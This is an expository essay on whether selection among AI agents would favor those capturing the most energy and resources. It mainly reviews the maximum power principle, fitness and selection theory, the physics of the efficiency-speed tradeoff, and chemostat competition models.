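# Would selection among competing AI agents favor those that capture the most energy and resources?

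## What it means for selection to favor energy capture

The maximum power principle is the claim that natural selection favors systems that take in and use energy as fast as their circumstances allow. The chemist and statistician Alfred Lotka proposed it for living things in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922). The ecologist Howard Odum later extended it to ecosystems, economies, hurricanes and stars, as Hall and McWhirter recount in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (2023). If the principle is correct, it may also apply to artificial intelligence. Companies run many AI agents, make more copies of the ones that perform well and shut down many that do not. This looks much like selection, which raises the question of whether it would favor the agents that draw in the most electricity, computing capacity and money.

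Using more energy can help or hurt an agent in competition, so it is not obvious whether selection would favor the agents that capture the most. An agent that uses more computing capacity can try more approaches to a problem and check its work more often, so it may win more tasks. But it also costs more to run, and whoever pays for it may prefer a cheaper rival that does nearly as well. Large animals face a similar tradeoff, since they can drive smaller ones off a carcass but need more meat to stay alive.

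An AI agent today is usually a language model set up to take several steps toward a task, such as searching the web or writing and running a program. The model reads and writes text in units called tokens, and its provider usually charges by the token. Each token takes some compute, meaning processing capacity on the chips that train and run AI systems, and somebody pays for the chips and their electricity. Copying an agent is easy by the standards of biology, since a trained model is a file of numbers that a company can load onto thousands of machines. Ending one is also easy, because an operator can stop the process, a customer can stop paying, or the developer can replace the model with a newer one. A bacterium builds its offspring out of the sugar it takes up, whereas an AI agent spends its compute on a task, and a person or company that sees the cost then usually decides whether there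 will be more copies.

### Power, efficiency, yield and fitness

Two strains of yeast feeding on sugar in bread dough can illustrate the difference between power, useful power, efficiency and yield. Suppose a cell of the fast strain takes in 10 units of energy an hour, uses 3 to stay alive and make new cells, and loses 7 as heat. A cell of the thrifty strain takes in 6 units an hour and uses 2.4 for the same purposes. Power is the energy taken in or converted per unit of time, which is 10 for the fast strain and 6 for the thrifty one. Useful power is the part that goes into maintenance, growth or reproduction, which is 3 and 2.4 respectively. Efficiency is useful output divided by energy input, so the fast strain is 30 percent efficient and the thrifty strain 40 percent. Yield is the growth or offspring obtained per unit of resource consumed. If both strains devote the same share of their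 useful energy to new cells, the thrifty strain produces a third more cells per gram of sugar.

Fitness is the expected number of viable descendants of an individual, relative to its competitors, and it can't be determined from any one of the other figures. If each strain grows in its own dough with the same amount of sugar, the thrifty strain ends up with more cells. But when equal numbers of both are mixed into one dough, the fast strain ends up as the majority because it multiplies faster until the sugar is gone. Supplying the sugar slowly instead of all at once could change the result again.

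The word "expected" in the definition also matters because, if fitness meant the number of offspring an organism happened to leave, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be an empty statement. Most philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a propensity, a disposition to leave offspring that may or may not be realized, depending on luck, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. The average number of offspring also doesn't fully determine how many descendants an organism leaves. If one organism's line doubles every year and another's alternates between one offspring and three, both average two, but after four years the first has 16 descendants and the second has 9. An organism that gorges in good years can therefore leave fewer descendants than a steadier feeder with the same average intake.

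### The conditions for selection

Selection is a change in a population that comes about because some inherited variants survive or multiply more than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of what it requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, listed three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behavior.
2. Different variants have different rates of survival and reproduction in different environments.
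3. Fitness is heritable, in the sense that the contribution parents make to future generations correlates with the contribution their offspring make.

Lewontin pointed out that selection can work through any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural inheritance, and not just through genes. This is why one can ask about selection among AI systems, though whether they meet the listed conditions is disputed. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster.

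Lewontin also described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues on strands of RNA in a test tube, together with an enzyme that copies them and the building blocks for new strands. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage came from its resistance. Selection favors whatever raises the rate of copying in a given environment, which may or may not be capturing more energy.

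The three principles are more a guide than an exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects two kinds of counterexample. A variant that leaves no more offspring than its rival can still take over if its generations are half as long, and a population in a stable balance between variants can satisfy all three principles without changing. The first case matters for a principle about power because power is a rate.

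### From Boltzmann to Lotka

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann connected Darwin with thermodynamics in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a lecture to the Imperial Academy of Science in Vienna on 29 May 1886. He explained that the objects around us hold an immense amount of heat that nobody can turn into work, because it is already spread out in nearly the most probable way. Getting work from heat requires a temperature difference, such as the one between the hot sun and the cold earth. Boltzmann argued that organisms therefore struggle "for entropy", by which he meant the usable, low-entropy energy passing from sun to earth. They do not struggle for raw materials, which are plentiful, or for energy as such, which every warm body contains. Plants spread their leaves to capture this usable energy, and animals compete for what the plants make.

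Lotka, whose aim Tanner describes in *Publish and Perish* as understanding nature in terms of energy, restated this as a contest for available energy. As Sciubba argues in *What did Lotka really say?* (2011), Lotka was writing throughout about exergy, the portion of energy that can do work. Even a large amount of lukewarm heat gives little advantage in the contest, because it can do little work.

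His argument, a deduction of a few pages, begins with species that compete for the same flow of energy. Those best at capturing it and using it to preserve themselves will come to make up more of the living world, in number or in mass. At this stage, energy only shifts from some species to others, and the total passing through living things may stay the same.

When there are energy sources that no organism is using, an organism that can use one increases the total energy flow without having to take anything from a rival, and selection will preserve and multiply it. Lotka reasoned the same way about matter. As long as there is spare matter and energy, organisms that turn more of that matter into living tissue will spread. Living mass then increases, and so does the energy flow, since he took the two to be proportional, other things equal.

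Even where matter has run short, organisms can increase the flow of energy by turning the same matter over faster. Lotka illustrated this with American farming, which at the time produced about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories of food a year, enough for some 105 million people. If farmers could make crops grow twice as fast and harvest twice a year instead of once, the same fields would feed twice as many people. Twice as much energy would pass through the system, even though the fields would hold no more crop at any moment.

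From these cases Lotka concluded that natural selection "tends to make the energy flux through the system a maximum", provided there is an unused residue of available energy, and of matter where matter is needed. Without that residue, a better-equipped organism could not increase the total flow. He also limited the maximum to the highest flow compatible with the constraints on the system. He conceded that he had not established what "compatible with the constraints" means, which is a serious gap. Unless researchers specify the constraints before a test, they could count anything that holds an organism below the highest conceivable flow as a constraint, and no observation could contradict the principle.

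Lotka also recognized, as his successors often overlook, that selection can only act on variants that exist, so evolution may not move toward greater energy capture even if selection favors it. He thought organisms that increase the flow of energy would probably appear eventually, because so many types of organism are possible. That is a reasonable guess about life on earth over long periods, but a weaker one about a small population with few variants.

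In an addendum to the paper, Lotka tried to reconcile his view with that of James Johnstone, whose book he had just read and who held that living processes slow the dissipation of energy. Where the supply of energy is limited, Lotka wrote, the advantage goes to the organism that is most economical with what it captures. Where the supply can expand, economy still helps, but sooner or later the contest will presumably be between two equally economical groups, one of which is better at tapping unused sources. Lotka therefore gave the advantage to the group that captures more energy only when both are equally economical. He did not say whether a wasteful type with a large intake would beat a frugal type with a small one, which is the case a buyer of AI services is likely to have in mind.

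Bettencourt's *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* makes a stronger claim. It argues that every organism needs available energy, that organisms harvesting more of it than others will sustain larger numbers and more mass, and that this must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Those laws do imply that organisms need energy, but they don't imply the rest, because harvesting requires leaves or muscle and exposes organisms to danger, and these burdens can outweigh the benefit of an extra unit of energy. Van Valen's *Energy and Evolution* (1976) more or less avoids this problem by equating fitness with the energy an organism has available for growth and reproduction, but then the statement that selection favors those with the most such energy is true by definition rather than a finding. *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology* (Chapman,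 Childers and Vallino, 2016) reviewed the literature and found no widely accepted theoretical derivation of the principle.

### Four claims under one name

Part of the trouble is that "selection favors energy capture" can mean at least four things:

- Selection favors the highest intake per agent, that is, the individual that consumes the most per unit of time.
- Selection favors the highest useful power, whatever the total intake.
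- Selection favors the highest population uptake, the amount that all individuals of one type consume together per unit of time.
- Selection favors the highest energy flow through the whole system, all types included.

Popular versions of the principle tend to focus on intake per agent. Hall and McWhirter come close to this when they summarize Lotka as saying that organisms that capture and use more energy than their competitors have an advantage, although the words "and use" make the claim partly about use as well as intake. A third strain of yeast that took in 15 units an hour and wasted 13 would lead on intake but trail both other strains on useful power.

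In 1955, Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton mainly added the restriction to useful power, along with an argument about the best trade-off between speed and efficiency. How much the restriction matters depends on what counts as useful. Van Valen divided an organism's energy budget into waste, maintenance and "expansive energy", the part left for growth and reproduction. He estimated that expansive energy was about 2 percent of the budget for both modern humans and a palm. Because that share is so small, even a large rise in intake could leave reproduction unchanged if maintenance and waste absorbed the extra energy.

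Population uptake is intake per agent multiplied by the number of agents, so it can rise while intake per agent falls. A hundred agents that draw 5 units each use 500 in total, while a thousand that draw 1 unit each use 1,000. Van Valen had another reason to prefer totals. He imagined two grass seedlings that each spread over a field by sending out shoots, which stay connected in one field and separate in the other. The second plant would be vastly more successful if one counted individuals, though the biological difference is trivial. AI agents present the same difficulty, since an operator can give a job to one long-running process or split it among fifty short ones. Changing what counts as one agent changes the intake per agent without changing the total for the type.

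Van Valen read Lotka's conclusion as being about energy flow through the whole system. He listed maximizing this flow as one of many rival answers to the question of what selection maximizes, along with numbers of individuals, biomass, efficiency and the chance of having any descendants after a long time. Chapman and colleagues instead attribute to Lotka a principle about organisms and credit Odum and Pinkerton with extending it to ecosystems. Hall and McWhirter find both Lotka and Odum ambiguous about whether the principle applies to organisms or whole systems. They add that modern science usually treats the behavior of the whole as the collective effect of selection on individuals, and they set the issue aside as unimportant for their purposes.

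The distinction between individual and whole-system energy capture matters for competing agents because a gain for one type need not be a gain for the whole. Van Valen observed that in a closed forest, light that one plant absorbs is lost to every other plant. A tree that outgrows its neighbors therefore captures more light but leaves the forest's total about the same. Recent work still uses the whole-system reading. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* (2026) builds on Lotka's sentence about total energy flux, and *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* (2025) describes work by Eric Chaisson that ranks organisms and human devices on one scale of energy flow per unit of mass. A rising trend on such a scale does not determine who wins a particular contest.

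Suppose an AI company halves the electricity each of its agents uses, then runs three times as many agents to meet customer demand. Intake per agent has fallen by half, but the population's total uptake has risen by 50%. The flow of energy through the whole system has also grown if the extra electricity came from new power stations, but not if it was diverted from other users.

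## The physical argument: speed, efficiency and useful power

Lotka argued that selection pushes energy flow upward, but he gave no reason to expect organisms to settle at a particular rate. Odum and Pinkerton proposed a reason in *Time's Speed Regulator* (1955). According to Hall and McWhirter, Odum had been puzzled by the low efficiency of photosynthesis. He and Pinkerton explained it by arguing that highly efficient processes are slow, so a competing organism does better to waste some energy and work faster.

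Machines face the same tradeoff between speed and efficiency. A 1984 article in Physics Today illustrates it with falling water that turns a paddle wheel to lift a weight. With unlimited time, the wheel can turn so slowly that all the available energy goes into lifting the weight. In any finite time, the machine loses some of that energy.

### Why useful power peaks at half the driving force

The simplest version of the argument concerns a force that drives a flow against a load. When one battery charges another, the force F is the voltage of the first battery, the load L is the voltage of the second, which pushes back, and the flow J is the electric current. Suppose the flow is proportional to the difference between force and load:

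J = k(F − L)

Here k stands for how easily current passes through the wires. Useful power is the flow multiplied by the load it works against, and the power drawn from the first battery is the flow multiplied by the force:

useful power = JL = kL(F − L)

power drawn = JF = kF(F − L)

Dividing useful power by power drawn gives the efficiency, L/F. With no load, the current runs at its fastest but charges nothing. With a load equal to the force, the two cancel and no current runs. In between, useful power follows a parabola that peaks exactly halfway, at L = F/2, where the efficiency is 50 percent. For a 12-volt battery and wires with a resistance of 2 ohms, the figures are:

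| Load (volts) | Current (amperes) | Power drawn (watts) | Useful power (watts) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 72 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 54 | 13.5 | 25% |
| 6 | 3 | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 18 | 13.5 | 75% |

The setting with the highest intake does no useful work. Odum and Pinkerton's argument therefore does not support the popular reading of the principle, that selection favors whatever consumes the most. The table also shows that loads of 3 and 9 volts deliver the same useful power, although the 3-volt load draws three times as much from the battery.

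The 50 percent is a share of the highest efficiency physically possible, which for a heat engine is well below 100 percent. *Thermodynamic selection* (Babajanyan, Koonin and Allahverdyan, 2022) modeled organisms as simple heat engines and found that useful power peaks at half the Carnot limit, the maximum efficiency of an engine running between two given temperatures. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin has a Carnot limit of 50 percent, so it would deliver the most power at 25 percent efficiency.

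The result also depends on the flow being proportional to the net force, which is a good approximation only when the force is small and may not hold even for tiny machines inside cells. *Efficiency of isothermal molecular machines at maximum power* (2012) finds that a molecular machine that works equally well forward and in reverse delivers maximum power at 50 percent efficiency. For other designs, the efficiency at maximum power is below 50 percent in at least one direction. Electrical engineers know the battery result as impedance matching, the practice of adjusting a load to its source. *Thermodynamics of metabolic energy conversion under muscle load* (2017) concludes that maximum power is one impedance-matching configuration and should not count as a fundamental principle.

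### Atwood's machine

Odum and Pinkerton also used Atwood's machine, then standard equipment in physics teaching, which consists of a rope over a pulley with a weight at each end. Hall describes it as a mine hoist in which a descending basket of rocks pulls up a basket of coal. If the coal is very light, it rises quickly, but little arrives and most of the energy turns to heat when the rocks hit the ground. If the coal weighs nearly as much as the rocks, a lot arrives, but very slowly.

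The best load is easy to calculate if one ignores friction and the weight of the rope and pulley. Let the rocks have mass M and the coal mass xM, where x is between 0 and 1. Gravity pulls on the difference between the two masses but has to move both, so the baskets accelerate at

a = g(1 − x)/(1 + x)

where g is the acceleration of a freely falling object. Starting from rest, they need a time of √(2h/a) to travel a height h. The work done on the coal is xMgh, and dividing it by the time gives the average useful power, which is proportional to

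x√((1 − x)/(1 + x))

This expression is largest when x² + x = 1, which gives x = 0.618. The rocks lose energy Mgh in each lift, so x is also the efficiency, and useful power peaks at about 62 percent efficiency. With 100 kilograms of rocks and a 10-meter shaft, a 50-kilogram load takes 2.5 seconds to rise, at an average useful power of about 1,980 watts. A 61.8-kilogram load takes 2.9 seconds and gives about 2,060 watts, and a 90-kilogram load takes 6.2 seconds and gives about 1,420 watts.

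Odum and Pinkerton put the optimum at 50 percent, but *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems* (Glazier, 2024) points out that this is an error. The correct figure differs from the battery's because nothing resists the motion of the rope, so the baskets keep accelerating, while the battery's current settles at a steady rate. The optimum also depends on other details. If the miners needed a minute to reload after every lift, the best load would be much heavier.

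Silvert (1982), in *The theory of power and efficiency in ecology*, rejected the standard analysis of Atwood's machine and concluded that the best efficiency depends on the particular system. For aquatic animals that forage optimally, he calculated an optimal efficiency below 50 percent when water flows smoothly around them and as high as 67 percent when the flow is turbulent. An organism's efficiency is therefore weak evidence for the maximum power principle if it is 50 percent, or against it if it is 65 percent, unless someone has first worked out the optimum for that organism.

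### From the best operating point to the winner of a contest

Odum later claimed, in a passage that Hall and McWhirter quote, that self-organization favors systems whose load is set for maximum useful power. The physics shows where useful power peaks, but showing that such systems prevail would take a separate argument that organisms running at that peak leave more descendants than rivals running faster or slower.

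One reason they might not is that energy usually costs something to obtain. Suppose that each unit of useful output is worth 1 and each unit of input costs c, a number between 0 and 1. For the battery, the net gain per unit of time is then

k(L − cF)(F − L)

which peaks at L = F(1 + c)/2. If input is free, the best efficiency is 50 percent, as before. If a unit of input costs half as much as a unit of output is worth, the best efficiency rises to 75 percent, and a battery running at maximum power gains nothing on balance, because its 18 watts of output are worth exactly what its 36 watts of input cost. A foraging sparrow pays this kind of cost in time exposed to hawks, and the customer of an AI agent pays it in money for compute. Maximum useful power is the best policy only where the supply is nearly free.

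Rivals that share a supply can also change what is best for each other. Babajanyan and colleagues considered two engines that share a limited flow of energy from an inexhaustible source, such as the sun. If the engines are identical and the flow covers 80 percent of what they would draw at maximum power, the one that moves first can run at its own peak. The second then has to run more efficiently, at 70 percent of the Carnot limit, where it takes in 40 percent less energy than the first but does only 16 percent less work. When the engines drain a finite source instead, the model favors lower efficiency. The researchers compare this with yeast cells that ferment sugar quickly when they could extract more energy from it by respiration. The model does not specify what the agents do with the work they extract, so it assumes, rather than shows, a link between work and descendants.

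A computer simulation, *02 OamLab V1.10*, comes closer to actual selection. In it, chains of Atwood's machines compete for a scarce resource, split in two and mutate, and the program removes the less fit. When fitness depends on both how fast a chain reproduces and how efficient it is, the machines converge on an efficiency of about 62 percent. But the programmer chose that definition of fitness, and the organisms in a pond may not multiply by the same rule.

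Organisms also probably don't always have to trade efficiency for speed. For example, if a young animal needs 6 units of energy a day to stay alive and puts the rest into growth, it grows by 4 units on 10 units a day, an efficiency of 40 percent, and by 14 units on 20 units a day, an efficiency of 70 percent. Its growth becomes both faster and more efficient because staying alive takes a smaller share of the energy. Glazier gives this as one explanation for the many cases in which biologists have found power and efficiency rising together. He expects tradeoffs mainly when organisms acquire food and joint increases mainly when they use it. He also cites Watt's argument that organisms cannot be understood through simple equilibrium machines, because they are far from equilibrium, and that selection can improve the speed and efficiency of their chemistry together.

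### What counts as useful

In Atwood's machine, "useful" has a clear meaning because whoever loaded the baskets wants the coal at the top, but nobody sets a load for an organism. An organism's energy use is usually considered useful if it goes into maintenance, growth or reproduction, though *A Reappraisal of the Principle of Maximum Power* (Gianinetti, 2026) calls this concept elusive. For example, a bird that shivers through a winter night turns food into heat, which normally counts as waste, but the bird would die without it. One can reclassify the heat as maintenance because it keeps the bird alive. But if survival determines which energy was useful, the claim that survivors have high useful power becomes circular.

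*Triadic Conceptual Structure of the Maximum Entropy Approach to Evolution* (2010), which supports the argument, holds that the natural selection of functions determines what counts as useful. This is a reasonable explanation of why organisms have the functions they do, but it can't also be evidence that selection maximizes useful power.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is to choose a measure of useful power before looking at which organisms survive. For example, an ecologist could define a plant's useful power as photosynthesis minus respiration, then see whether the plants with the highest values take over. The claim could then turn out false, since a plant might produce the most sugar and still lose to a neighbor with deeper roots. Odum sometimes said that the principle, like natural selection, was extremely difficult if not impossible to test directly.

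Odum and Pinkerton also allowed for exceptions. They wrote that higher efficiency is better where raw materials are scarce, and Odum later added that parts of a system that specialize in storage can run above 50 percent efficiency to maximize power for the whole. Both exceptions are plausible, but researchers would have to specify them before a test, as with Lotka's constraints.

AI agents pose less of a problem in one respect, because a customer sets the task and can judge whether the agent has done it. But work useful to the customer helps the agent multiply only if the customer responds by running more copies of it.

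### Fast growth and stable biomass

Gianinetti also argues that the simplest version of the principle is a truism. If several microbes can live on the same dish of nutrients and are otherwise equal, the one that uses the energy fastest will grow the most. This follows from the assumptions, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

Once the dish is full, the fast grower can expand only by displacing the others. Gianinetti thinks the fastest grower usually doesn't win that contest. Grass dominates an abandoned field at first because it grows faster than trees. Trees put a lot of time and energy into building wood, but eventually they stand above the grass and intercept the light first. Both kinds of plant can capture most of the available sunlight, so the trees win because of their position, not because they capture more energy in total.

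Gianinetti therefore makes the principle conditional on competition. In the revised version, the dominant species or ecosystem is the one that uses available energy at the highest rate while coping with predators and other feeding relations and outcompeting the alternatives. Success is seen in stable biomass, the living material that a species or ecosystem accumulates and keeps for decades, centuries or longer. The comparison applies only to alternatives that could live in the same place, so a deep-sea vent community cannot be meaningfully ranked against the Amazon rainforest.

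The revised principle is easier to test than one about useful energy because an ecologist can weigh biomass without knowing who will survive. Yet Gianinetti counts only "useful" biomass, meaning material that helps the system persist, grow or capture more energy later. This excludes a thick layer of peat, for example, which may have built up only because dead plants decayed slowly. Testing the principle therefore still requires a judgment about which biomass helps the system in these ways, though the problem is milder than with useful energy. The words "while outcompeting" also make the principle partly circular, so it does little to predict who will win unless one can identify the better competitor in advance.

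A more basic problem is that biomass is a stock and power is a rate. Suppose a stand of trees adds 1 unit of tissue a year and each unit lasts 100 years, while a meadow adds 5 units a year that each last one year. The trees eventually hold 100 units and the meadow only 5, although the meadow builds tissue five times as fast. Gianinetti acknowledges that biomass growth is no longer linked to energy flow in mature ecosystems, and points out that an old forest can store a great deal of energy while adding hardly any more. The revised principle may describe which ecosystems last, but it is no longer clearly about maximum power.

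### Disputes over Odum's thermodynamics

Lotka claimed less than Odum did. His principle, which Sciubba renames the "maximum exergy rate principle" in *What did Lotka really say?*, does not specify a best efficiency, so an error in the analysis of Atwood's machine does not affect his argument. Sciubba reports that Lotka still thought the principle deserved a place beside the laws of thermodynamics.

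Odum later restated his principle in terms of emergy and empower. Emergy is the total available energy of one kind, usually sunlight, used directly or indirectly to make a product, and empower is the flow of emergy per unit of time (*Self-organization and the Maximum Empower Principle in the Framework of max-plus Algebra*, 2017). Hall and McWhirter note that critics question the accuracy of emergy figures because nobody can say how far back in time the accounting should go.

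In 1993, Månsson and McGlade made the broadest attack on this work, arguing that energy takes so many forms in an ecosystem that no single measure can represent all of it, and that data and models contradict the principle at many scales. A reply in the same journal, *Toward a more holistic ecology, and science* (1993), rejected the verdict that Odum's use of energy concepts was "wholly discredited". It conceded that he may not have carried over refinements from microscopic thermodynamics faithfully, but questioned whether ecology needs them, and praised him for taking on complexity that most ecologists avoided. This is a fair defense of Odum's ambition, and a rough theory can be useful, but the reply does not address the contrary data.

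### Maximum entropy production

The maximum power principle is easy to confuse with the maximum entropy production principle, which says that a system kept away from equilibrium will settle into the state that produces entropy as fast as its constraints allow. A system's rate of entropy production is the heat it gives off per second divided by the temperature of its surroundings. In the battery example, heat output is highest with no load, when the wires turn all 72 watts into heat. At maximum useful power they turn only 18 watts into heat, so the two principles predict different settings.

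Scientists disagree about how much the maximum power and maximum entropy production principles differ in nature. Chapman and colleagues consider them more similar than different and hold that ecosystems maximize power and entropy production together. Lotka's wording gives this view some support, because he defined energy flux as the available energy "absorbed by and dissipated within the system per unit of time". But Sciubba finds that Lotka's principle can be restated as a principle about entropy only under rather strict conditions.

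Hall and McWhirter argue that evolution selects for the useful energy an organism absorbs and spends on survival and reproduction, rather than for dissipation. In their view, a high rate of entropy production is only a by-product. A deer that burned twice as much food without moving faster, staying warmer or raising more young would produce more entropy but gain no advantage.

Gianinetti reaches the same conclusion from the existence of forests. If living things maximized dissipation, they would release energy as soon as they captured it, so they would store none and have no biomass. This argument works against the idea that organisms maximize dissipation at every moment. It is weaker against the idea that they maximize it over longer periods, because a tree that stores energy in leaves and wood can capture and dissipate more sunlight later. Gianinetti also accepts that life slightly increases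 the entropy production of the whole planet, partly by darkening its surface and moving water into the air.

The theoretical basis of maximum entropy production is disputed. Many ecological papers rely on a derivation by Roderick Dewar, but Grinstein and Linsker, in *Comments on a derivation and application of the “maximum entropy production” principle*, found an error that invalidates it for systems far from equilibrium, which include all living things. The principle has had some success with climate, where Garth Paltridge used it to roughly reproduce the temperatures measured in the earth's atmosphere. But *A null model for testing thermodynamic optimization in ecological systems* (2011) points out that ecologists have proposed a family of such principles, in each of which some quantity is maximized or minimized, and that some of them cannot hold in the same system at once.

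*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) tested the idea on silver particles suspended in alcohol. Under a high voltage, the particles link into chains that conduct electricity and give off heat. The researchers connected two samples in parallel to one power supply, with a resistor that limited the power they could draw. Usually only one sample developed a conducting chain, because that chain lowered the voltage across both samples and left too little for the other to form its own.

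The circuit also has a 50 percent point. As a chain grows, its resistance falls, and the power released inside it peaks when its resistance equals that of the supply circuit. The whole circuit then dissipates half of its possible maximum. The chains kept growing past this point, so the power inside them fell while total dissipation approached its maximum, with most of the heat now coming from the supply circuit. Total dissipation also approached its maximum when a sample had no rival, though slightly less closely, so a chain does not need competition to grow past its own point of maximum power. Han and colleagues regard the contest between samples as a physical form of natural selection, but the chains leave no offspring that inherit their properties, so the contest lacks one of Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by selection.

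## Mathematical models: which competitor wins a limited resource

The physics of batteries and pulleys shows how fast a machine can do useful work, but predicting which competitor wins also requires counting births and deaths. Ecologists do this with equations that track the number of competitors of each type and how much of the resource they leave for one another. The winner depends largely on how the resource arrives.

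### Unlimited supply

When there is more food than the competitors can eat, each type multiplies at its net growth rate, which is births minus deaths per individual per unit of time. Suppose one type of bacterium has a net growth rate of 0.5 per hour and another 0.4, and both start with a thousand cells. After a day the faster type outnumbers the slower by a factor of e^(0.1 × 24), or about 11, and its lead keeps growing. Food wasted by the faster type doesn't change this result, because enough remains for both.

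Even here, selection favors the type that adds cells fastest after replacing those that die, so high intake alone is not enough to win. This net growth rate is closer to useful power than to intake.

Loreau, de Mazancourt and Holt (2004) write in *Ecosystem Evolution and Conservation* that growth rate is a reasonable measure of fitness for pioneer species in temporary habitats, but not for species that compete in more stable ones. Once plants have used up much of a nutrient, their further growth depends on how well they tolerate low levels of it.

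### Constant supply and the R* rule

The simplest model of a limited supply is a chemostat, a stirred vessel that receives fresh nutrients at a constant rate and loses an equal volume of its contents, cells included. Let D be the fraction of the contents that leaves each hour. A type of cell will be washed out unless it grows at a rate of at least D.

Cells grow faster when there is more food, but only up to a limit. The usual formula is

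growth rate = mR/(K + R)

where R is the resource level in the vessel and m is the growth rate with unlimited food. K is the resource level at which the cells grow at half that top rate, so a low K means that they feed well even when food is scarce. A population holds steady when its growth rate equals D. Solving for R gives the lowest resource level at which the type can maintain its numbers:

R* = KD/(m − D)

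Under the R* rule, which the ecologist David Tilman developed, the type with the lowest R* will displace all the others because it lowers the resource to a level at which it can still replace its losses but its rivals can't.

Suppose the incoming liquid contains 20 units of the resource. Type A can grow fast but needs plenty of the resource to do so, with m = 1 and K = 10. Type B has half the maximum growth rate but grows well when the resource is scarce, with m = 0.5 and K = 1. If 20 percent of the contents leave each hour, A alone would leave 2.5 units of the resource in the vessel. A few B cells added then would grow at 0.36 per hour, above the loss rate of 0.2, so they would spread. They would eventually bring the resource down to 0.67 units, where A grows at only 0.06 per hour and dies out.

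At a loss rate of 0.45, the result reverses. B alone would leave 9.0 units of food, enough for A to grow at 0.47 per hour and invade. B needs so much food to keep up with the faster losses that its low K no longer gives it the advantage. The winner changes at a loss rate of about 0.44, where both types have an R* of 8.

The model also gives each type's population uptake. Whatever flows in and doesn't flow out again must have gone into cells, so a type living alone takes up D(20 − R*) units per hour:

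| Loss rate | R* of A | R* of B | Uptake of A alone | Uptake of B alone | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 3.50 | 3.87 | B |
| 0.45 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 5.32 | 4.95 | A |

In both cases the winning population as a whole necessarily takes up more of the resource, because a lower R* means that less of it leaves the vessel unused. *Competition between phytoplankton and bacteria* (2012) applies the same accounting to a more complicated mixture of microbes, in which the best free-living competitor uses whatever the liquid and the attached microbes don't hold.

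The claim that selection favors the highest intake per agent fails in this model. A can take in food twice as fast as B, but B wins at the lower loss rate. At its own steady state, each type takes in just enough per cell to replace its losses, so their intake per cell is identical if both need one unit of resource per unit of new cells.

Yield doesn't determine which competitor wins either. If B needed two units of resource per unit of new cells but still grew at the same rate at every resource level, its R* would be unchanged and it would still win at a loss rate of 0.2. B would reach 9.7 units of cells, whereas A alone would have reached 17.5.

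Mathematicians have also proved the rule for other growth formulas. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) covers any number of species and more general growth functions, and uses the term "break-even concentration" for R*. *Competitive exclusion for chemostat equations with variable yields* (2010) extends the rule to yields that change with the resource level, under certain conditions on growth and yield. The rule has also done fairly well in experiments. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about 75 percent of tests supported Tilman's theory.

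The rule can hold even when competitors produce the resource themselves, as *How public can public goods be?* shows for microbes. Producers exclude non-producers if they keep enough of what they make to offset the burden of making it. If they share too much, the non-producers win.

The link between a low R* and high uptake is less general than the rule itself, because it depends on the resource arriving at the same rate however much the competitors consume. If the resource regrows, as a fish stock does, the type that can survive on the fewest fish may deplete the stock until the total catch falls.

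For AI agents, a rough counterpart to R* is the lowest supply of paid work at which a type of agent can still cover its costs. An agent that is cheap to run could cover its costs with small jobs that would lose money for an expensive one. Its type might then do more of the available work, even though each copy used little compute. This comparison doesn't show whether the type as a whole would use more compute, because the limited resource here is paid work, not energy.

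Conte, Gonella and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling cell populations metabolism and competition under maximum power constraints*, simulated a similar contest between normal plasma cells in bone marrow and those of the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The cancer cells grow only 3 to 10 percent faster (0.0143 to 0.0153 per hour, against 0.0139), yet they drive the normal cells to extinction within a few years to decades. Their population ends up taking in more energy and giving off more heat. But the model assumes a fixed efficiency, so intake, useful power and waste heat must rise together, and the model can't show which of them selection favored.

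### Several resources at once

Most organisms can live on more than one resource. In 1970 the ecologist Robert MacArthur showed that when several consumers compete for several resources, their populations settle at the sizes that minimize a certain quadratic function. The ecologist Marino Gatto later interpreted this function as the sum of the productivity of unused resources and the energy the consumers need for upkeep. On this interpretation, competition tends to reduce the amount of the supply that is wasted, but it doesn't increase consumption regardless of how much energy upkeep requires.

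*The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle* (Marsland, Cui and Mehta, 2019) generalized MacArthur's result by describing the resources instead of the consumers. Without consumers, the resources would settle at their unused levels. With consumers, levels at which any species could still grow can't last, because that species would multiply and eat the surplus. Of the remaining levels, the community settles at those closest to the unused levels. A new species can invade only if it can grow at the current levels. Each successful invader therefore pushes the resources further from their unused levels.

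With a single resource in a chemostat, this principle is the same as the R* rule, because a lower resource level is further from the supply level. Marsland and colleagues applied the principle to measurements of two rotifers, microscopic animals that feed on algae. An individual *Brachionus calyciflorus* can take in up to 0.0927 micrograms of carbon a day, and a *Brachionus rubens* up to 0.0202. In their calculation, *B. rubens* can still invade an established population of *B. calyciflorus*. It produces about 73 offspring per microgram of carbon, compared with 14 for *B. calyciflorus*.

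Marsland and colleagues suggest that a community that moves resources further from their unused levels will typically turn more of the available resources into biomass. This is probably right in many cases, but an example with two sugars shows that it isn't guaranteed.

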